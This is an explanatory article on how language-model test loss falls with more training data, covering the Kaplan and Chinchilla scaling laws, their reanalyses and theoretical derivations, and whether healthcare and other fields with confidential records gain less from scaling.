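# How Language Models Improve with More Training Data, and Why Scarce Data Matters in Healthcare and Other High-Stakes Fields

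## Training data, test loss and the argument about scarce data

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words before it. The large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks trained on trillions of words, mostly from the web. As the training set grows, a model's error on text it has not seen falls along a smooth curve. Researchers can fit that curve to small training runs and use it to forecast the error of larger ones. They call the fitted formulas scaling laws, and one that predicts error from the amount of training data is a data scaling law.

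Hospital notes, law firms' client files and bank records are harder to collect in bulk than web pages because they are confidential. Several medical papers conclude that models will improve less in such fields than they have elsewhere. Whether that is right depends on what test loss measures and how it changes with more training data.

### Predicting the next token

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains training through a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951. One player picks a passage, and the other guesses it piece by piece from left to right, learning the right answer after every miss. Shannon's players guessed letters, and in his example the guesser missed the first three letters of "room" but then guessed the "m" correctly.

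Training a language model is much the same game, with billions of rounds. The pieces are tokens: units of text, often a word or part of one. English tokens mostly match words, while Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. In a patient's coded record, a token can stand for a diagnosis, a drug or a test result. The model also does more than name one guess, since it spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. In the textbook's illustration, the words "So long and thanks for" lead to a probability of 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answer. (This is a real attraction in medicine, where labelling takes an expert's time.)

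The penalty for each prediction, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(correct token)

Suppose a note reads "the patient was discharged home", and after "discharged" the model gives "home" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.01. It doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

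The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. If four successive tokens had the probabilities just listed (0.25, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01), the average would be 1.70 nats, and the last token would account for about two thirds of it. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. An average of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would be at the high end of the scale, with a loss of about 10.8 nats.

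Jurafsky and Martin point out that perplexity depends on how a system cuts text into tokens, so two models with very different token sets are hard to compare. The same is true of loss per token. For example, comparing a loss of 1.5 nats on coded hospital events with the same loss on English prose tells us little.

The network's parameters are the numbers inside it that training can change, and their count (N) is the usual measure of a model's size. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on that batch. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens.

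Test loss is the same average, computed on text that the developers kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues collected about 22.9 billion tokens of web pages and reserved 660 million of them for testing. The separation matters because a model can get a very low loss on its training text by memorising it. Even a perfect model would not reach zero loss on new text, because the preceding words do not always determine what comes next. A sentence about a patient, for example, might end with the patient going home, to a nursing home or back to surgery. The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model.

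### Compute, repeated passes and fine-tuning

Dataset size (D) is the number of tokens that a model trains on. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and for a standard language model a simple estimate is good enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For the Llama model above, the total is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more data, and the split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

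An epoch is one full pass over the training data. If a hospital trains a model for four epochs on a billion tokens of notes, it pays for the compute to process four billion tokens, but the number of unique tokens (U) is still one billion. The difference between tokens processed and unique tokens is easy to miss in published figures, and it matters a great deal where data are scarce.

After enough passes over a small dataset, a model starts to overfit. It learns its training examples in ways that make its test loss, the loss on unseen examples, rise while its training loss keeps falling. The standard remedy is early stopping, which means ending training once the loss on held-out text stops falling. Kaplan and colleagues did this when they trained a model on smaller and smaller subsets of their web text. Their smallest subset had about 20 million tokens, so few that one epoch took only 40 parameter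 updates, and the model began to overfit very early.

Developers usually train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, a long stage on a large body of unlabelled data. In fine-tuning, they train the resulting model further on a smaller set to suit it to a task or field. Jurafsky and Martin give legal and medical text as examples of material that the pretraining data may not cover well enough. When fine-tuning consists of more next-token prediction on text from the new field, they also call it continued pretraining. It uses domain data, which are real records from the field where people will use the model. In healthcare, much of this data is stored in the electronic health record (EHR), a patient's history of diagnoses, tests, drugs, visits and notes.

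### What a power law looks like

A quantity follows a power law when it is proportional to another quantity raised to a constant exponent. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual form for loss. With dataset size as the resource that grows, it reads:

L(D) = L∞ + A × D^(−β)

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss and A is a constant. The scaling exponent β sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as data multiply. Subtract L∞ from both sides and take logarithms, and the formula becomes

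log(L − L∞) = log A − β × log D

This equation gives a straight line with slope −β when excess loss is plotted against the amount of data with logarithmic scales on both axes. Each step of a given length to the right multiplies the data by the same factor, and each step of a given length down divides the excess loss by the same factor. Zhao warns that if a researcher subtracts the wrong floor from the loss, the exponent will be wrong too.

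Take β = 0.1, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues fitted for web text, and an excess loss of 1 nat at the start:

| Data, relative to the start | Excess loss (nats) | Log₁₀ of data | Log₁₀ of excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 3 | −0.3 |

The values in the two right-hand columns form the straight line. The two left-hand columns show that, with this exponent, halving the excess loss takes about a thousand times as much data. They also show that early data help the most. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.21 nats and the third lowers it by 0.13, although the third takes a hundred times as many additional tokens. If a field's records follow a law like this, a field with few usable records is on the steep part of the curve, where more of them would help most.

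### High-stakes domains

Here, a high-stakes domain is a field where a wrong output can seriously harm someone and the records are usually confidential. Healthcare is the main example, followed closely by law and finance.

*Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey of models' tendency to produce fluent but false statements, lists clinical harm, legal liability and financial loss among the direct results.

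In finance, an invented figure or a garbled summary of a company's accounts can lead investors to put money in the wrong place. In law, a model can cite a case that does not exist. Tolerance for error is therefore low in both fields. In the National Academies' *making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, Pappas, who chaired a study committee on the subject, said that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent performance, while engineers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of about one in a billion.

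Confidentiality is the other half of the definition. In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a safety test for language models from the professional codes of the American Medical Association, the American Bar Association and the CFA Institute, which certifies financial analysts. They found the duties of confidentiality and avoiding harm among the principles in those codes. Confidentiality also requires technical care because an attacker can sometimes extract names, phone numbers and addresses from a model that was trained on them. Jurafsky and Martin single out health records as a case where such leaks are especially serious.

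A field must meet both parts of the definition. Weather forecasting doesn't, because many of its measurements are public, even though its errors can kill people. Law is a borderline case, since courts publish many of their judgments but lawyers keep their clients' files private.

### The argument

The argument that such fields gain less from scaling has five premises.

1. Test loss on a field's own records falls predictably as the amount of such records in training grows. "Predictably" means that researchers could fit a curve on small collections and forecast the loss on larger ones, as they do for web text. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) puts this as a question: do the gains known from language models recur when developers train larger models on more patient data?

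2. Developers can use only a small part of these records for training. The claim is about access, since a hospital system may hold millions of notes that no outside developer can touch. *Project Imaging-X* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets, blames privacy law and institutions' intellectual property policies. *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings*, which works with waiting-list data from a Chilean public health institution, adds that a task may simply be too new to have many examples.

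3. Repeating the available records soon stops helping. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) names medical data among the acutely scarce kinds and treats training for several epochs as the practical response. It then asks how many epochs a model can go through before its performance degrades. The word "soon" carries most of the weight in this premise, because a small archive would go a long way if a hundredth pass were as useful as the first.

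4. Neither general text nor synthetic records fully replace the real ones. Synthetic data are training data that a model or simulator produced. On general and published material, *MedPMC* (2026), which describes a collection of images and text from the medical literature, presents the collection as a complement to clinical data from the place of use and not as a replacement. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) attributes general models' clinical failures to the shortage of health records in their pretraining data. On synthetic notes, *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) accepts that they may differ from real ones in distribution, and still wants validation on real documentation. The premise leaves room for substitutes to help a good deal, so long as some gap remains.

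5. The loss reduction forgone would have improved decisions that matter. Test loss averages over every token, including routine phrases that no treatment depends on, so this is a separate claim from the others. Researchers often check it with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with some outcome, such as death in intensive care, above a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025) describes loss on held-out records as a strong proxy for clinical usefulness.

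The conclusion is that high-stakes fields gain less from scaling than fields with plentiful text, though models could still be very good at medicine already and continue to improve. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* makes the related argument that scarce annotations and highly varied data make scaling less regular in medicine. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, a review of systematic reviews, names data scarcity as a core barrier to reliable performance in healthcare.

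The conclusion depends on the model being what Zhao calls data-limited, meaning that it has too little data for its size, so additional parameters go undertrained. A scarcity of real records does not produce this condition by itself. If a developer could train on the same notes a hundred times without loss of value, or generate convincing new ones, having few originals would matter little. The argument therefore depends on its claims about repetition and substitutes as much as on its claim about access. It also needs the link between prediction and decisions, because without that link it would show at most that models predict hospital prose somewhat less well than they might.

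## How test loss falls as the training set grows

Researchers were plotting learning curves, which show error against training set size, decades before ChatGPT. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) begins its list of studies that characterised the power law in neural networks with a 1993 paper by Cortes and colleagues. Theorists in the 1990s expected error to fall with an exponent of 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on their assumptions, but it fell much more slowly in real applications.

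A team at the Chinese technology company Baidu made the first broad survey of them. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, cut each training set into random subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. For every subset they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on a fixed set of held-out examples. The whole exercise took roughly 50 years of processor time. They found a power law in every task, but with very different exponents:

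| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.0656 | about 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.0936 | about 1,600 times |
| Translating German to English | Share of wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Recognising speech | Share of wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
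| Classifying images | Share of wrong first guesses | 0.309 | about 9 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponent β, since halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. The tasks use different measures of error, so the column compares them only loosely. Still, error seems to fall much more slowly with added data in language than in the other tasks. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), which extended these results, projected that language tasks would need the most data to reach their targets.

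Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. Two different designs for predicting words had nearly identical exponents. The curve was also flat at the start, where image models trained on fewer than about 25 images per class did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected the curve to flatten again at the far end, where only irreducible error remains, but none of their real tasks had reached that point.

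*The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, called the power law only a good candidate, because such studies rarely ran statistical tests or tried other formulas. Barkeshli and colleagues have since compared power laws with exponential curves. When they varied the amount of data, power laws fitted their loss curves with 50 to 100 times less squared error. This rules out one obvious alternative, though a fairly weak one.

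### A curve for web text

The best-known data scaling law comes from Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. Their corpus, WebText2, consists of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up at least a little. They trained transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. To isolate the effect of data, they took one design with about 700 million parameters and trained it, with early stopping, on subsets of different sizes. The losses fitted this formula:

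L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

For 22 million tokens, the fraction in brackets is about 2.45 million, and raising it to the power 0.095 gives a predicted loss of 4.05 nats. For 23 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 2.09 nats. Each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.095), or about 0.94, so halving the loss takes roughly 1,500 times as much data. Here D is the number of unique tokens in the subset, regardless of how many times a run repeats them.

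The constant 5.4 × 10¹³ has no fundamental meaning, because it depends on the vocabulary and tokenization. The formula also has no term for irreducible loss, so it predicts zero loss with unlimited data, which is impossible. Kaplan and colleagues said that the trend must eventually level off, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

A second formula covers model size and data together:

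L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

The fitted values are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. The data exponent, α_D, is slightly higher than 0.095 because this fit used runs with many model sizes. The first term in the square brackets is the penalty for a small model, the second is the penalty for a small dataset, and the larger of the two mostly determines the loss.

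With 200 million training tokens, increasing a model from 100 million to one billion parameters lowers the predicted loss from 3.30 to 3.25 nats, which hardly justifies the tenfold increase in size. The small dataset limits both models. With 23 billion tokens, the same increase lowers the predicted loss from 2.77 to 2.37 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a loss penalty from too little data.

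The joint formula fitted very well except on the smallest subset, of about 20 million tokens. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggests that such a small dataset might follow different rules, so the formula may not apply to a small archive of records.

The paper's advice on how to spend compute proved more controversial. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data as only C^0.27. By this rule, someone with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

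### Chinchilla and the compute-optimal ratio

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that such models were far too big for their data. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

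The easiest method to picture uses IsoFLOP curves, along which compute is constant. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) The researchers fixed a compute budget and trained models of many sizes on it. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, the budget and the model size determine the number of training tokens. They then plotted final loss against model size. The plot is U-shaped because small models lack capacity and large ones use up the budget after too few tokens. The researchers fitted a parabola to the points, and its minimum gave the best model size for that budget. They repeated this for nine budgets and fitted a power law to the nine best sizes.

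The best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51, where C is training compute. A second method gave an exponent of 0.50 for both. A developer who doubles the size of a model should therefore also double its training tokens, keeping about 20 tokens per parameter. A model of GPT-3's size should have had 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

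"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared its scaling law with the earlier one from "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" by training the model size each recommended for a budget of 10²¹ operations. The earlier law recommended about 4.7 billion parameters, which left enough compute for about 35 billion training tokens. The newer law recommended about 2.8 billion parameters, which left enough for about 60 billion tokens. The smaller model, trained on more data, reached a lower loss.

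The larger check was Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used about as much compute as that of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. It also had lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

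Their third method was a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports the fit L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. For Gopher, the size term is 0.05 nats and the data term is 0.25, so limited data added five times as much loss as limited model size. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.16. Shrinking the model raised the loss by 0.03 nats but freed compute for more training tokens, which lowered it by 0.09.

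All the runs behind these fits used less than one epoch of data, so the ratio applies to tokens the model has not seen before. A single pass through 10 billion tokens of clinical notes would be enough to train a compute-optimal model of about 500 million parameters.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it over a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. The earlier study used one long schedule for every run, so models measured partway through were tested before the rate had finished falling. Their loss was therefore too high, which made short training on less data look worse than it was.

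This was a sensible guess, but it turned out to explain little of the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then corrected the set-up one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as C^a. On one collection of web text it moved like this:

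| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| The 2020 set-up, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Counting the output layer's computation | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning rate's decline to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size, with no decline | 0.497 |

(The value to compare with the first row is 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues found that in their raw results and reduced it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size.)

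The first correction matters because the output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, takes a large share of the computation in a small model. Leaving it out missed about 10 percent of the computation for the largest models in the study and about 90 percent for the smallest. The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total, so small models needed extra tokens to finish it. This inflated the estimate of the best amount of data when compute was low, which made that amount seem to grow slowly as compute increased.

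Matching the decline of the learning rate to each run only moved the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571, and the exponent in the last row is 0.497 without any decline. Porian and colleagues found that a declining rate lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split between model size and data.

Other work also points to differences in how parameters are counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) used Chinchilla's own formula to generate artificial results for small models, left out the parameters of the embedding table (which converts tokens into numbers), and recovered an exponent close to 0.73. Barkeshli and colleagues approximately reproduced both the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws from a single set of two-layer networks, depending on whether they counted those parameters.

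So the older law was mostly an artefact of small models. A developer with few records may well be training small models too, and would be wise to check the same details before trusting a fitted curve.

### The reanalysis of Chinchilla's formula

Chinchilla's formula had a problem of its own. The first two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants in the formula implied about 70 at Chinchilla's scale. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, went looking for the reason. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its colour. Then they fitted the same formula again:

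| | Published | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model-size exponent α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The published fit contained two mistakes. The exponent was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The more serious mistake was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. Stopping early also explains why the original confidence intervals were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that it would take some 600,000 training runs to justify them. The original team confirmed the fitting mistake.

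The correction restored support for the well-known ratio but changed the formula, so β = 0.28 is the wrong value for estimating the benefit of more data.

Doubts about the formula's shape remain. It adds the size term and the data term separately, so the benefit of more data is the same for a tiny model as for a huge one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed on two large sets of training runs that this isn't quite true. The formula was accurate when model size and data were in balance, but its errors grew to several percent when one was large and the other small. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, which brings back the interaction in the 2020 formula:

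L(N, D) = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

On their own runs, this reduced the average error in forecasting the largest models' loss from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. On the other set, the error fell only slightly, from 2.5 percent to 2.3 percent. At a loss of 2 nats, a 5 percent error is 0.1 nats, which is not far below the gain from a tenfold increase in data at large scale. The simpler formula does worst in unbalanced cases, such as a big model trained on few records.

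### Why exponents from different formulas are not comparable

The data exponent is 0.095 in the 2020 law and 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. Most of this difference comes from how the two formulas treat irreducible loss, so it doesn't mean that one team's models learned from data about four times as fast as the other's.

Kaplan's formula applies the power law to the whole loss, while Chinchilla's applies it only to the part above the floor E. Suppose that the second is right and the model is so large that only data matter, so that L = E + B / D^β. The slope of the total loss on a plot with two logarithmic axes is then:

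slope = −β × (L − E) / L

The exponent that a straight line would show is thus β multiplied by the share of the loss that more data could still remove. That share shrinks as data grow. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the numbers are:

| Training tokens | Loss above the floor (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.59 | 2.41 | 0.090 |
| 50 billion | 0.25 | 2.07 | 0.045 |
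| 500 billion | 0.11 | 1.93 | 0.021 |

At 5 billion tokens, within the range of the 2020 study, the apparent exponent is 0.090, close to the study's 0.095, even though the true β in this example is 0.37 throughout. The two formulas can therefore describe nearly the same curve over that range with exponents that differ by a factor of about four.

The two formulas also give very different estimates of how much data it would take to halve the loss. Under the first, halving the total loss takes about 1,500 times as much data, while under the second, halving the part above the floor takes about 7 times as much. Both estimates can be right because they concern different quantities. An exponent near 0.1 comes from a fit to the total loss, so applying it to the loss above the floor makes additional data look far less useful than it is.

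Barkeshli and colleagues found the same effect in published models. For six Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, leaving the floor out of the fit nearly halved the exponent for model size. In other cases the exponents fell by more than half. They also note that a loss curve with a floor should bend on a plot with logarithmic axes, so a perfectly straight line on such a plot is not as reassuring as it seems.

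Nobody can measure the floor directly, and a fit that overestimates it will also overestimate the exponent. There is also no single true exponent. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted Chinchilla's runs separately for each model size, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. A claim that clinical records have a "steeper" or "shallower" law than web text therefore means little unless both fits used the same formula, treated the floor the same way and covered a similar range.

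### Training past the ratio

Developers now train the models they release on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) includes data on 257 base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Among models that use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter for those with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 billion to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 billion to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had a median of 1,640 tokens per parameter in use. The largest models can be much closer to 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had about 37.

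Chinchilla's ratio may still be correct, since it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for every answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives this cost as the reason for training small models on more text than the ratio recommends.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is a good example. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the same compute could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters to a loss about 0.05 nats lower. That model would have cost nearly ten times as much to run. (The formula is least reliable for such unbalanced models, so the 0.05 is a rough figure.)

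Extra tokens keep helping well past the ratio. In an experiment in *Hyperloop Transformers*, a standard model with 238 million parameters reached a perplexity of 14.65 after 12.5 billion tokens (already more than 50 per parameter) and 12.15 after 100 billion. Training on eight times the data lowered the loss by 0.19 nats.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses 20 tokens per parameter as a reference point but warns that the figure came from one family of models, one tokenizer and one mixture of data, and that the best ratio may differ elsewhere. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding by the Chinese company DeepSeek that the best ratio is lower when the data are of higher quality. If that also held for carefully edited clinical text, it would ease the shortage somewhat.

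Developers now typically train small models on far more data than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter calls for. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines will probably want a small one, perhaps with 7 billion parameters. Training it from scratch would take 140 billion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, but about 7 trillion at today's median for models of that size.

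## Why the curve is close to a power law

The formulas for test loss describe how it falls but don't explain why. The reason matters to anyone with an unusual kind of text, because the exponent should be much the same for web pages and hospital notes if it comes from how neural networks learn, but could differ between fields if it comes from the text. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the leading hypothesis as a combination of both, in which the data have a power-law structure and networks are good at exploiting it.

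### How more data extends the usable context

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent from two measurable properties of text. They propose that a model with little training data can use only the last few tokens before the one it is predicting. Tokens further back also carry information, but a small sample is not enough to distinguish that information from coincidence.

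The derivation starts with pairs of tokens that are n places apart. Suppose "antibiotics" often comes ten tokens after "fever". The correlation is the difference between how often this happens and how often it would happen if the two words were unrelated. Cagnetta and colleagues put these differences for all pairs of tokens into a matrix and take its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in it. The strength falls with distance:

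correlation strength ∝ n^(−β)

(This β is a property of the text. It is different from the scaling exponent β in the earlier formulas.)

Any count from a finite sample is noisy. With P training tokens, the noise in these frequencies is proportional to 1/√P, so a model can detect a correlation only if n^(−β) is larger than some multiple of 1/√P. Solving for n gives the greatest distance at which context is still useful:

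n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

With β = 0.88, ten times as much data extends this distance by a factor of 3.7.

The other property is how much the extra context helps. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal reader who has seen the n tokens before it. It falls towards a floor, H∞, which is the irreducible loss:

H_n − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

A model that can use only n* tokens of context cannot do better than the uncertainty at that distance. Putting n* in place of n gives the scaling law:

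L(P) − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The curve is steep if context removes uncertainty quickly (a large γ) or if distant tokens stay strongly correlated (a small β), since a model then needs less data to detect the correlation.

### Tests on stories and encyclopedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. The number of possible contexts grows too quickly with length to measure γ the same way, so they trained models on as much of the text as they could and measured how the loss fell as the context got longer. Different network designs gave matching curves, which suggests that γ depends on the text rather than the network design.

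They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, checking that a larger model would not have done better. The last two rows show 95 percent intervals:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent in trained models, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
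| Exponent in trained models, first 12 points (TinyStories) or 8 (WikiText) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

This is a good result for a formula with no constants fitted to the learning curves. However, the agreement on TinyStories gets worse as larger datasets are included in the fit, and the last interval barely overlaps the prediction. This may be because the usable distance is approaching the longest context that the model accepts, where Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail.

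A more demanding test is to plot the loss separately for each context length. According to the theory, these curves differ only in scale, so dividing P by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make them coincide. They nearly do on both texts, except that the curves for a Llama-style model on TinyStories line up best with a β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured value.

The WikiText estimates are less reliable than the TinyStories ones. The estimate of γ comes from only three points. The estimate of β covers distances up to 32 tokens, and correlations fall at a different rate beyond that. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), which also models how uncertainty falls with context, found that the curve for Wikipedia bends more sharply than its theory predicts.

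The fits of γ and the learning curves also omit an irreducible-loss term, although the formula describes only the loss above that level. The exponents in the table are therefore comparable with Kaplan's 0.095, not with the 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. Finally, the usable distance in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. It is unknown whether the same mechanism governs models that train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

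### The assumption of fast learning

A model can make errors because it can't reach useful context, or because it uses the context it can reach poorly. The derivation assumes that the second kind of error shrinks faster than the first as data grow. If the second shrinks as P^(−δ), the exponent of the whole curve is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues checked this on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, using training sets at least ten times the minimum size needed to detect correlations at each distance. The remaining error fell faster than P^(−γ/(2β)) at every length.

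They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, for n-gram models (which predict from counts of short token sequences) and for kernel methods (which combine features fixed in advance). The number of possible contexts grows so quickly with their length that these methods would take too long to learn what to do with each one. A hospital that trained one of these simpler models on its notes should therefore expect a flatter curve than the formula gives.

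The formula also isn't a proven limit for better designs. Convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, can learn artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure from less data than the same reasoning predicts they need.

### Skills and facts with power-law frequencies

An older explanation comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which supposes that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, called quanta. One quantum could be continuing a numbered list, and another could be knowing the usual dose of a drug. In this account, a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first.

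Suppose the k-th most common quantum is useful for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that learning it takes some minimum number of examples, τ. In D training tokens, the number of quanta that appear often enough is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). The loss due to all the rarer ones then falls as a power law:

L(D) − L∞ ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

For example, if a fact matters for one token in 10 million and a model needs 100 examples to learn it, the training set must have about a billion tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this theory to small datasets and adds that the examples must be in the unique data, because repeated passes do not create new rare skills.

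Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. It has 500 puzzles, and some come up far more often than others. To solve each one, a network must determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros is odd or even. Networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. The data exponent was substantially higher than predicted when α was small, apparently because early stopping ended training before the networks had learned some of the puzzles.

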